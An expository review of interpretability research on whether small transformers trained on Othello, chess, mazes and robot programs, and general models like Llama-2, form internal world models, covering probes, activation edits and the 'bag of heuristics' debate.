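This test uses no probe, so a probe can't account for the correct answers. But we can't tell from correct answers how the network found them. It might keep a representation of the board, or it might search the move list for a piece's last known square when needed. Toshniwal and colleagues found that networks did worse when they could only attend to the latest 50 tokens, or about 25 moves. With 50,000 training games, the share of legal destinations fell from 92.9% to 86.0%. A network that carried a complete board forward would have little need for the older moves.

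### Decoding and editing a chess position

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) looked inside networks trained on chess games. Karvonen suspected that Othello networks trained on human games had done poorly because there were so few games, and so trained networks with 8 and 16 layers on 16 million human chess games, about 120 times as many. The larger network's moves were legal 99.8% of the time, so a network can learn the rules from human games if there are enough of them. Memorisation doesn't explain this, because in a sample of 100 of the network's games, none still matched a training game after ten turns.

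Karvonen's networks read ordinary chess notation, one character at a time. The notation makes the task harder because "Nf3", for example, records that a knight moved to f3 but not which square it left. To identify the square that is now empty, the network has to determine which knight could have made the move.

Karvonen trained linear probes to classify each square as empty or as holding one of 12 kinds of piece (six per side). The probes were right for 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% for probes on an untrained network. The untrained baseline is high partly because at least half of the squares are empty at any time.

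To test whether the network uses this board, Karvonen deleted pieces from it. If the network was about to move a pawn from c2, for example, the edit subtracted the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" from the activations and left the list of moves unchanged. Karvonen then sampled five new moves and checked whether they would be legal on a board without that pawn. Across 5,000 positions, the edit raised the share of sampled moves that were legal on the changed board from 40.5% to 92.0%.

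This test is less demanding than the one for Othello, which compared the network's predictions with all the legal moves on the edited board. Without an edit, most of the illegal moves were attempts to move the deleted piece, so an edit that only discouraged the network from moving that piece would also have raised the score. But such an edit would not produce moves that are legal only with the piece gone, such as moving a queen onto the vacated square. At least 6.6% of the edited network's moves were of this kind, since only 85.4% were legal on the original board. The edits also had side effects, and in one example they made the positions of other pawns less distinct.

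### Estimating the players' skill

Unlike random games, human games have players of different skill levels. Knowing a player's skill helps predict the next move, since a weak player is more likely to leave a queen undefended. The moves were the only information about skill in the training text.

Any list of chess moves leads to exactly one board position, so a program can compute the position with certainty. It can only estimate a player's skill, because a beginner and a master may start with the same ten moves, and later moves only make one or the other more likely. A network that represents skill has therefore estimated one of the hidden causes of the moves, whereas the board position is a consequence that it can work out from them.

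Karvonen used linear probes to distinguish players with Elo ratings below 1550 from players rated above 2050. Elo ratings rise and fall with players' results. The probes were right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for probes on an untrained network. Because a player's moves don't determine their rating, nobody knows how close 90.5% is to the best possible score.

For the edit, Karvonen subtracted the network's average activations in 2,000 games between weak players from those in 2,000 games between strong players. This gave a skill vector to add to the network or subtract from it. The edited networks played Stockfish, a chess program, at its weakest setting, which corresponds to a rating of about 1300. The table shows win rates in per cent over 5,000 games, with draws counted as half a win:

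| Network and starting position | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers, normal | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

The losses from subtracting skill are weak evidence, even though over 98% of the network's moves stayed legal, because many kinds of disturbance would make it play worse. A disturbance is less likely to improve play by accident. The improvement was small in normal games but large after random openings. Karvonen suggests that twenty random moves look like the work of bad players, so the network goes on to predict bad moves. Consistent with this, the skill probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. On this account, the edit mostly restored an ability that the network already had.

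### Games designed to cause illegal moves

A network that is right in nearly every chess position can still fail in rare ones. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) searched for such failures in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. They call a chess model sound if its top prediction is a legal move after every possible legal game, so one counterexample shows that a model isn't sound.

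Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 models, using four training methods and six collections of chess games, and none was sound. In their main attack, an adversary plays White and on each turn chooses the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. This attack succeeded at least 97% of the time against the 12 models trained on random games. Even an opponent that moved at random got an illegal reply in 10.7% of attempts from a model trained to predict the next token in 16 million human games.

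This is compatible with Karvonen's 99.8% legal-move rate. If errors were independent, a model with that rate would make an illegal move in about 8% of games where it makes 40 moves. An adversary can look for positions where errors are more likely.

Another attack chose the moves that made a linear probe least accurate at decoding the board. If the model's predictions depended on the decoded board, this attack should make the model predict many illegal moves. But against all 12 models trained on random games, it succeeded less often than random moves did. For the standard model trained on 10 million random games, the attack's success rate was 54.1%, compared with 67.3% for random moves. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded board has no causal role in most of their models.

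Balogh and Jelasity's probes read only the last layer, and other experiments suggest that this is the wrong place to look. In an Othello network, researchers could still decode the board from the last layers, but edits there had no effect. Similarly, when Karvonen edited one layer at a time in the 8-layer chess network, the best edit, in a middle layer, succeeded 85.5% of the time, while an edit to the last layer succeeded 42.5% of the time, about the same as no edit. Balogh and Jelasity's result is a good reason not to treat a successful probe on the last layer as evidence that the network uses what the probe decodes, but it doesn't refute the evidence from edits to middle layers. The illegal moves are a more serious problem for the claim that these models have learned the rules of chess, because an adversary can easily find legal games in which they occur.

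*Chess-World-Model* (2026) uses a benchmark of 10 million games to train networks to output the whole board after every move. Researchers can then compare how well different network designs track the board when training includes the correct answers, but the results can't show whether a network would develop an internal representation of the board from predicting moves alone.

### Adding and removing paths in a maze

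Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, trained transformers on mazes of up to 7×7 cells. The input describes the whole maze by listing every pair of connected cells in random order, with a semicolon after each pair, and then gives the start and the target. The network has to output the path between them. The mazes have no loops, so there is only one correct path.

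Spies and colleagues studied two networks, nicknamed Stan and Terry. Stan solved 96.6% of its mazes and Terry 94.3%. The networks differ mainly in how they encode a token's position in the text. In the first layer of both, some attention heads at each semicolon attended to the two cells just before it. This would let the network store the connection between those cells in one place, at the semicolon, where later layers could use it.

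To find these records, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a longer list of numbers, most of which are zero for any one input. The method is meant to handle superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Ideally, each number in the list corresponds to one feature, and researchers don't have to decide in advance which features to look for.

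In Terry, a single feature marked each connection. Stan had two, one for the particular connection and another active for connections in general. When the researchers replaced the attention heads' output with its average from mazes without a given connection, the feature for that connection changed. The two methods, one examining attention heads and the other examining features, had therefore found the same mechanism.

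Spies and colleagues then changed the features and checked whether the network's path fitted the altered maze. They added a connection by setting its feature to a high value at every semicolon, and removed one by setting its feature to zero. Adding connections generally worked better than removing them. In Stan, additions succeeded in 35% of cases and removals in none.

Removing connections failed in Stan because each test had to start with a maze that contained an extra connection, and Stan couldn't handle lists of connections longer than those in its training data. Yet it could often use an extra connection added directly to its activations. This suggests that Stan had trouble reading longer lists rather than using a map with more connections.

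Spies and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry may mean the networks rely more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent. Removal may also be harder because the connection is still in the input, where later layers might read it again.

Earlier researchers had used linear probes to decode connections from maze networks, but their edits failed. Spies and colleagues think that in networks like Stan, a probe's direction mixes the feature for one connection with the general connection feature, so an edit along it disturbs both. If so, the networks did use the map, and the edits failed because they used the wrong direction.

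### Following a program's steps

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a network with 350 million parameters (adjustable numbers) on programs for a simulated robot. The robot moves around an 8×8 grid with obstacles and markers. The programs are written in a simplified version of Karel, a teaching language, with five instructions: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up.

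Each training text showed five starting grids, the five final grids a program would produce from them, and then the program itself, but never the grids in between. After training, Jin and Rinard gave the network new pairs of grids, and 92.4% of the programs it wrote turned every starting grid into the right final one.

Probes were then trained to predict the robot's state after each instruction from the network's activations. The state consisted of the robot's direction, its position relative to where it started, and whether it faced an obstacle. In the second half of training, the probes' scores and the share of correct programs rose closely together.

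As with Othello, the probe might be working out the state itself, here from a list of the instructions so far. Random labels, as in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, can't test this, because no procedure for carrying out instructions would produce them. Jin and Rinard instead changed the meaning of the language:

1. They kept the network, its programs and its activations exactly as they were.
2. They gave the instructions new meanings. In one version, "turn left" and "turn right" swapped meanings. In another, all five instructions changed, so that "turn right" meant "move forward", for example.
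3. They ran the same programs again under the new meanings, which produced different states.
4. They trained new probes to read these states from the old activations.

If the activations held only a list of instructions, a probe should be able to learn one set of meanings about as easily as another. If the network had already worked out the robot's real state, the original meanings should have an advantage. The table gives the probes' combined score for the three properties, in per cent:

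| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All five changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| Nonlinear, one hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Nonlinear, two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The original meanings always scored highest. But an altered language might simply be harder to follow. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, worked out when the comparison is fair. Let acc(A, B) be the probe's accuracy when the network has learned language A and the probe has to read states from language B. For an original language M and an altered one M′, they require

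acc(M′, M′) ≥ acc(M, M)

acc(M, M′) ≥ acc(M′, M)

The altered language must be at least as easy to probe as the original, both when the network has learned the language in question and when it has learned the other one. What researchers want to know is acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M), the accuracy that the probe owes to the network having learned the right language. Measuring this directly would mean training a second network. But by the second condition,

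acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M) ≥ acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′)

and the right-hand side only requires a new probe. If it is positive, the network must have contributed.

Swapping left and right should meet both conditions, because it only exchanges the names of two instructions, and a network that starts with random weights would learn either version equally well. The drop in that column is therefore good evidence that the activations contain more than a list of instructions. The drop is small, but the robot's path under the swapped meanings mirrors the real one unless obstacles interfere, so a capable probe can work out much of one path from the other. Changing all five instructions caused larger drops, but these are harder to interpret. Four of the five new instructions turn the robot, compared with two in the original language, so its direction changes more often and may be harder to track.

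Jin and Rinard also tested whether the network was recalling states it had seen. Training programs had at least six instructions, so the training text never showed the result of a shorter program. The strongest probe still read the robot's direction correctly 87% to 89% of the time after each of the first five instructions. The linear probe did better at the sixth instruction than at the fifth (59.9% against 51.5%), which suggests that the network also recalled some states.

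The experiment changes what the probe has to learn but doesn't alter the network's activations during a run. It therefore supports the claim that the robot's state can be decoded from the activations and that the network did some of the computation needed to produce it. It doesn't show that the network uses the state to write its programs.

### Small models of complete worlds

The networks in all these experiments are small, with about 19 million to 350 million parameters. Each learned only from text about one world, so modelling that world was the main way to improve its predictions. Because the rules of each world are known exactly, researchers could compute the correct value of every property they probed except the chess players' skill, and could work out what a network should do after an edit. The results may not carry over to general language models, which learn from text about many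 different situations, much of it incomplete, mistaken or invented.

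## One procedure or many local rules

Probes and edits can establish that a network represents the board and uses that representation, but they don't show how the network works out the board from a list of moves. A programmer would write one short procedure that applies to every square: after each move, look outwards from the new disc in all eight directions and flip any discs that it traps. A network might instead use many narrow rules, each concerning a few squares and right only in some cases, whose combined outputs nearly always give the correct board. Researchers call this a bag of heuristics.

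### A rule for one column

In July 2024, a team of student researchers published an interim report that examined individual neurons to find out how Othello-GPT computes its board. Each layer has 2,048 neurons in addition to its attention heads. Each neuron computes one number from the residual stream, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the stream. Researchers can compare the fixed vector with the probe directions to find out which squares the neuron affects and which label it favours.

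*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a case study that accompanies the report, traces a neuron in the second layer. The neuron follows this rule:

If the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".

A4 is on the edge of the board, and the other three squares continue from it in a straight line. If the move on A4 flips any discs, they become "yours", because the other player moves next.

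Two neurons in the first layer help determine whether the rule applies. One activates when a player moves to A4. The other activates if B4 does not appear before A4 in the move list, which means B4 is empty. It then keeps the second-layer neuron inactive. Three attention heads carry the necessary information from the earlier move on B4.

The rule doesn't check the colours of the discs, so it can be wrong. Suppose Black plays A4 to trap a white disc on A5. B4 and C4 also hold white discs, and they stay white because D4 is empty. White moves next, so both are "mine", but the neuron shifts them towards "yours". In a sample of 50 games, B4 and C4 were both "yours" after the move on A4 in 37. In six games at least one of them was empty, and the neuron stayed inactive, as the rule requires. In the other seven, at least one was "mine" and the neuron activated anyway. Other neurons and heads corrected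 this, though in some games not until the fifth layer.

This evidence is detailed but covers a very small part of the network. In the game where the case study started, the rule accounted for 20% to 25% of a single change, in which the network's label for C4 moved from undecided to "yours" between the first and second layers. Two similar neurons directly contributed about another 30%. The students also found that the rule doesn't recur at other places on the board, as it would if the network applied one general procedure everywhere. They observed that the decoded board often shifts back and forth over the first five layers, as one would expect if many unreliable rules were adding to and correcting each other's output.

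Some of what the students found was more regular. To record which squares are occupied, the network has a first-layer neuron for each square that detects a move there. One attention head brings in the square played one move ago, and another brings in the square played two moves ago. Their best guess was that the network computes colours with a bag of independent heuristics, but they could not rule out that it had also learned a single succinct algorithm.

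### Neurons that recognise legal moves

After computing the board, the network has to find the legal moves, which are the empty squares from which a line of the opponent's discs runs to one of the player's own. *othello gpt 1* (2025) describes a neuron in an Othello network that activates strongly for one such line, when F2 is empty, F3 holds an opponent's disc and F4 holds one of the player's own. The neuron then raises the probability of F2.

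There are 1,036 of these patterns on the board, between 15 and 18 for each square. The students tested how well single neurons detect them, using a score that is 1 only if a neuron activates whenever one of its patterns is present and never otherwise. They found 610 neurons that scored above 0.99 for a group of patterns that all make the same move legal. In the fifth to seventh layers, such neurons covered 75.2% of all patterns, or 90.6% with the threshold lowered to 0.9.

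Disabling one of these neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by an average of 1.5% and hardly affected other moves. Disabling one in the last layer instead raised the probability of its move by 15%. The students suggest that the last layer lowers the probabilities of legal moves because the training games were random, so the best prediction gives every legal move the same probability.

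In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a decision tree for every neuron to predict its activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions, such as whether D4 is "mine" or whether a disc has just flipped. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%). When they replaced the well-predicted neurons in whole layers with the outputs of their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing the same neurons made its predictions much worse.

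They also tested whether the rules were as specific as the trees suggested. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two patterns that make it legal, for example one along a diagonal and one along a row. They disabled the neurons that respond to the first pattern and measured the effect on positions where only the first pattern was present and on positions where only the second was. The results were noticeably weaker for the 12 squares next to the centre, so Singh and colleagues also calculated averages without them:

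| Effect on the move | All squares, first pattern | All squares, second pattern | Outer squares, first pattern | Outer squares, second pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop in probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Probability fell below 10% of its original value | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Probability fell below 1% of its original value | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The paper's abstract describes the effect as roughly 5 to 10 times stronger for the first pattern. That fits the most favourable measures for the outer squares, but the average drop in probability was only about twice as large. Even on the outer squares, the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability in about two thirds of cases. Singh and colleagues conclude that the network must also have other ways of predicting these moves. Their trees can miss some of them, because a pattern with three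 trapped discs involves five squares, one more than a tree can test in sequence.

These neurons are good evidence for many local rules but weaker evidence for heuristics. The rule for legal moves is a list of alternatives, since a move is legal if at least one line has the right pattern. A set of neurons that covers the whole list implements the rule exactly. The A4 neuron is different because its rule gives wrong answers even when it applies exactly as described. The case for a bag of heuristics therefore depends mainly on the earlier layers, which compute the colours, and Singh and colleagues found that their trees described those layers less well.

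### Copying and flipping colours

Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a write-up of a bachelor's thesis, proposed a more uniform mechanism for part of this work. Maar suggests that most of Othello-GPT's attention heads, those that follow only one player's moves, copy each square's colour from earlier moves as a kind of weighted average, with more weight on recent moves and on moves at which the disc flipped. In one example, the network's early layers had wrongly recorded D3 as white at move 18, although it had flipped to black at move 16. At move 19, the average gave the flip enough weight to correct the error. The neurons then only have to add the new disc and flip the discs it traps.

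To test this, Maar reduced the activations to a few directions, mainly those for a square's colour and whether it had just flipped. Maar then compared the attention layers' output from these reduced activations with their real output. A probe read the same colour from both for 81.8% of discs, and agreement reached 97% for some combinations of square, layer and move. Maar considers the mechanism a rough approximation of what the heads do.

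Maar then looked for neurons that flip discs. One neuron in the second layer seemed to respond when a disc on H7, G6 or F5 traps a diagonal line of discs that ends at C2. If each such rule has its own neurons, those neurons should be enough to produce the right flips. For each move, Maar worked out which rules applied and fixed all neurons except those for these rules at their average activations. The predicted flips were no more accurate than when all the neurons were fixed, except in later layers, where many neurons counted as relevant and so were not fixed.

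Maar calls this mild evidence against the view that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules, but notes that the experiment covered only one set of rules and that the code might contain an error. The result also fits a looser version of the bag of heuristics, in which each flip depends on the combined outputs of many neurons with overlapping rules. Isolating a few of them would then fail for the same reason that the A4 neuron explains only about a quarter of one change. Singh and colleagues cite Maar for global flip circuits that are not based on rules, a stronger claim than Maar makes.

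### What happens at an illegal move

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, studied the rules by looking at violations. They had Othello-GPT generate 1,000 games by choosing each move at random according to its predicted probabilities. In 885 of the games, every move was legal. If errors were spread evenly, about one move in 500 (0.2%) would be illegal. This is higher than the 0.01% error rate of the model's top predictions because random choice sometimes selects an unlikely move.

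Cao and colleagues also took computer-generated games of random legal moves and replaced one move with an illegal one. The illegal move was either on an occupied square, on a square where it trapped no disc, or one that only the opponent could make. A linear probe on the sixth layer separated legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A second probe, which also classified the kind of violation, was 78% accurate, compared with 25% for guessing.

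The same probe works for all squares, so the network's activations respond to illegal moves in partly the same way wherever they occur on the board. But many separate rules could all contribute to one shared direction in the activations, and Cao and colleagues did not edit the activations to test whether the network uses that direction. The probe's errors are also odd for a network with a general procedure for checking moves. The probe was least reliable on moves to occupied squares, which are the easiest violation to detect from the list of moves because the same token appears twice.

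They also tried to detect violations without training a probe on examples of them. After an illegal move, the activations tend to change less than usual from one move to the next. A score based on this difference ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one 68% of the time, which is better than chance, but the scores for legal and illegal moves still overlap a lot.

### Several rule sets in one network

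If a network's board consists of nothing but rules fitted to one game, a second game with different rules should require a separate board. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, tested this by training eight-layer networks on pairs of games. They used ordinary Othello and three variants:

- In NoMidFlip, only the two discs at the ends of a trapped line flip. If Black traps four white discs, the middle two stay white.
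- In DelFlank, trapped discs leave the board, and a move is legal if it is next to one of the player's own discs. The game also starts from a different position.
- Iago has the same rules as Othello but scrambles the tokens, so that the token for one square now stands for another.

Each mixed network trained on 20 million games of each kind. Chawla and colleagues measured performance with the score

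α = 1 − D(P‖Q) / D(P‖U)

where P is the correct distribution over next moves, Q is the network's prediction, U gives all moves the same probability, and D measures how far one distribution is from another. A perfect prediction scores 1, uniform guessing scores 0, and anything worse is negative. All the networks scored above 0.98.

In the network trained on Othello and NoMidFlip, the probe directions for the two games were almost the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in the early and late layers. For Othello and DelFlank, it was about 0.67. Chawla and colleagues edited the network's internal board during one game using the directions from the other. This changed the network's predictions nearly as well as using the game's own directions, even for DelFlank. The network therefore uses largely the same internal board for both games, although the same moves can lead to different positions.

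For Iago, by contrast, the directions were no more similar to Othello's than random ones (0.03), but applying a single rotation to one set in each layer raised the similarity to 0.98. Rotating random directions raises their similarity only to about 0.68. Chawla and colleagues also found one rotation that worked for the activations in all but the last layer. When they fed the network an Othello game and rotated its activations, it predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly. Without the rotation, it scored −2.9.

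They interpret this as a shared, abstract structure that doesn't depend on the tokens. The arrangement of the board is the same in both games, but the network stores the two boards along different directions. It may therefore have learned the same solution twice, even though the second game is the first with new names. NoMidFlip is better evidence of sharing, because there the network reuses the same directions.

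Many sequences of moves are legal in both Othello and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards. The network allows for both boards with a small mechanism in its middle layers. Neurons in the fourth layer mark the squares on which the two boards differ, and one attention head and the neurons in the fifth layer pass this information on. To test the mechanism, Chawla and colleagues looked at moves that are legal in only one of the games. Without an edit, 48% of the probability on these moves went to the ones legal in Othello. Pushing the mechanism towards Othello raised this share to 68%, and pushing it towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 1%. The same kind of edit to another head in the fifth layer had no effect.

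This division between a common board and a small switch is more orderly than one would expect from unrelated rules. But it shows only how the network stores the board, not how it computes the colours. Thousands of local rules could produce results in the same format, whichever game they come from. The sharing also depends on what is useful in training. DelFlank games almost never remain legal in Othello for more than about ten moves. When Chawla and colleagues gave the mixed network longer sequences that were legal in both games, fifth-layer probes read the Othello board with about 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only 67%. The network had largely stopped representing the DelFlank board, which it rarely needed in training on such sequences. The experiments cover only small networks trained on pairs of games in equal amounts, and none tested a network on a game missing from its training.

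### Arithmetic and looking ahead in chess

Heuristics also appear outside board games. Mitchell reports in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that other papers have found collections of heuristics that probably underlie transformers' imperfect ability to do arithmetic and plan routes. The arithmetic finding is informative because the general procedures are short and well known, and a network that had learned one would have little need for many special cases.

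The best evidence on the other side comes from a much stronger chess network. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. The engine normally combines this network with an external search through possible moves. Jenner and colleagues switched the search off to test whether the network itself looks ahead to future moves or only recognises promising patterns.

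In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. A network that looks ahead should represent the rook move before it chooses the knight move. Leela's network treats each square as a token, so the researchers could look for this information on the square h4. Their test had four steps:

1. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker version did not, since these are less likely to yield to simple patterns.
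2. They changed a detail of each position, such as one piece, so that Leela's choice changed a lot and the weaker network's choice changed little.
3. They copied the activations for a single square from the changed position into a run on the original.
4. They measured how much this lowered the log odds of the correct first move.

At a later layer, copying the activations for the target square of the player's second move (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any square unrelated to the moves or the changed detail averaged 0.55. An attention head two layers later often carried information from the second move's target square back to the first move's target square. Removing this single connection, one of about 1.5 million attention values in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over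 a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe could identify the player's second move with 92% accuracy in positions where the network found a single best line.

This result is hard to explain by heuristics that only judge the current position. But the puzzles were chosen to require looking ahead, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position. The effects were also weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply wasn't a capture on the square of the first move. Because the network receives the board directly, the result provides no evidence about how a network could work out a board from moves.

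Leela's network also has rules that apply over the whole board. Jenner and colleagues found 22 attention heads whose connections follow knight moves, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. The input format makes this easier. A transformer applies the same weights to every token, and in Leela each token is a square, so one knight head can handle all 64 squares. In Othello-GPT each token is a move, and the vector at each move has to represent the whole board. A neuron there that reads A4 and B4 can't also apply its rule to D4 and E4. Some of Othello-GPT's local rules may therefore result more from its input format than from a failure to learn the general pattern.

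### Whether many rules can amount to a world model

Mitchell compares Othello-GPT's board to Ptolemy's model of the heavens, in which planets move on small circles that themselves move around larger ones. Ptolemy's model made mostly accurate predictions, but she considers it inferior to an orrery. If the students are right, she argues, the network's board has similar faults. It isn't efficient, because it is hard to use for answering new questions, and it isn't abstract, because its rules wouldn't carry over to other versions of the game, such as one on a 10×10 board. She thinks such collections of rules can behave like a human mental model in familiar situations but break down in sufficiently new ones.

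She argues that a world model needs more than a representation of the board that the network uses. Othello-GPT still has a world model by the more modest definition of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg.

Readers of the students' report raised a different objection, that a network of this design may have no better option. Working out which discs a move flips requires knowing the board before the move, which depends on all the earlier flips. A person can update the board after each move, up to 60 times in a game, but a transformer can't, because each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed at previous moves. If the sixth layer completes the board at one move, the network can't use that board at the next move until the seventh layer. A chain of exact updates, one per layer, could therefore cover no more than eight moves. The network has to work with partial results, and rules that are probably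 right may be close to the best it can do.

This argument covers only one natural procedure, so it doesn't prove that no exact method would fit into eight layers. But shallow rules are clearly enough to produce mostly legal moves. Hazineh and colleagues found that even a network with one layer and one attention head does this, although it cannot chain updates.

A related reply is that an algorithm can be hard to recognise when all its steps run at once. A circuit that adds two numbers in a few parallel steps is made of many simple logical operations, none of which looks like addition. The circuit still carries out an algorithm, because a short description can generate all of it. By this standard, the number of rules in Othello-GPT matters less than whether a short description could generate them all.

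The two halves of the network give different results on that test. A short description generates the patterns for legal moves: every combination of square, direction and possible number of trapped discs. Neurons in the later layers cover most of these combinations. No such description generates the A4 rule, because it ignores colours and doesn't recur elsewhere on the board. Maar's copying mechanism would be a general part of the colour computation, but it is only approximate, and nobody in these studies has explained how the network computes most flips. So the evidence that the colours come from a bag of heuristics consists of a few rules traced in detail and the lack of a better explanation.

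Mitchell's example of a larger board is also difficult to use as a test, because Othello-GPT has only 60 move tokens and none for squares outside its board. A fairer test would keep the same board but remove from the training data every game in which, say, a player traps discs along one diagonal. A network with a general rule for lines should handle that diagonal correctly the first time it comes up, whereas a network with a separate rule for each line should fail.

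The network's size may also matter, because 25 million parameters give Othello-GPT plenty of room for special cases in a simple game. Mitchell suspects that people form abstract models partly because their memory and processing speed are limited, and that machines might need similar constraints. The students suggested training smaller networks, which might have to find more general rules.

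## Places and dates inside general language models

Unlike the networks trained on games and mazes, a general language model learns from ordinary writing. News reports, novels and travel guides mention cities, usually without giving their coordinates. If the model's activations still reflect where cities are on the globe, the model has learned something that few of those texts state directly.

### A map and a timeline in Llama-2

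Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map of the world from Llama-2, a family of language models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They collected names of places with known coordinates, and names of people, artworks and news headlines with known dates. They ran each name through the model and recorded the residual stream at its last token. They then trained linear probes by ridge regression, which finds the weights W that minimise

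‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

Each row of A holds the activations for one name, and the matching row of Y holds its coordinates or date. The term ‖Y − AW‖² is the probe's squared error. The penalty λ‖W‖² keeps the weights small, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise individual names.

The table shows R² for names that the probes had not seen, at a layer 60% of the way through each model:

| Names | Number | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion |
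|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

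Larger models did better on every list. Accuracy rose over the first half of the layers and then levelled off. The New York scores were low, as Gurnee and Tegmark had expected, because many of the names are obscure. Nonlinear probes never improved a score by more than 0.02, so the information they recover is stored in a nearly linear form.

Asking for the latitude and longitude before giving the name barely changed the scores, so the location can be decoded whether or not the prompt includes that request. Putting ten random tokens before the name did lower the scores, which surprised Gurnee and Tegmark.

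### Countries as a substitute for coordinates

Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that these scores could mislead. Suppose the activations contain only a separate direction for each country. A linear probe could then give the direction for France a weight equal to France's average latitude, and do the same for every other country. All French places would land in the middle of France, and the map would still look good. But the geography would come from the probe's training coordinates, because the model would represent only which country each place is in.

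Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, calculated that a predictor given each place's true country, which outputs that country's average coordinates, reaches an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. These scores are higher than any of the Llama-2 models achieved, so a high R² for places worldwide can't show that a model represents more than countries.

To separate the two explanations, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one whole country missing and tested them on places in that country. They measured the proximity error, which is the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to a place's true position than its own prediction is. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the 70-billion-parameter model:

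| Missing from the probe's training | Error when included | Error when missing |
|---|---|---|
| One country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| One US state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| One New York borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| One century (historical figures) | 0.115 | 0.119 |

When a country or state was missing from the probes' training data, errors for its places rose by half in some cases and more than doubled in others, but stayed well below chance. The probes usually placed a missing country in the right direction from the centre of the map but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model itself represents positions. They noted that the model might instead represent places as members of nested regions, some of which cross borders. For example, a direction in the model's activations for "Western Europe" would lead a probe to put French places near Germany and Spain even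 if it had never been trained on places in France.

The result for centuries looks better, but the test is easier. The probe is trained on the centuries on either side of the missing one, so it only has to interpolate between them.

### Geography from word counts

Simple statistics about which words occur together already contain some of this geography. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, showed this for the 50 largest US cities, using newspaper articles and no neural network. Their method, Latent Semantic Analysis, starts from a table of how often each word occurs in each paragraph and compresses it to 300 numbers per word. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar numbers, even if they never share a paragraph. They compared every pair of cities using these numbers and arranged the cities on a flat surface so that similar ones were close together.

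Across three newspapers, the horizontal and vertical positions correlated with the real coordinates at between 0.29 and 0.61 for longitude and between 0.32 and 0.44 for latitude. The best of these results corresponds to an R² of only about 0.37. When students marked the same cities on a blank sheet, their average positions correlated much more strongly, at 0.81 and 0.83. But the newspaper method never used real coordinates, whereas a probe learns from thousands of them. It also can't distinguish north from south, because flipping a map leaves all its distances unchanged.

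In 2012, Louwerse and Nick Benesh used the same kind of analysis to recover an approximate map of Middle-earth from *The Lord of the Rings*.

A fairer comparison uses the same probe on word statistics and language models. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) did this with 3,527 cities in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*. For word statistics, they used Word2Vec, which gives each word one fixed vector learned from the words that tend to appear near it. Linear probes on Word2Vec had about 50% less error than probes trained on shuffled coordinates. The reduction was 36% for GPT-2 and about 55% for the best language model, the large version of BERT. Average errors ranged from 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres, which is roughly accurate enough to identify the right continent.

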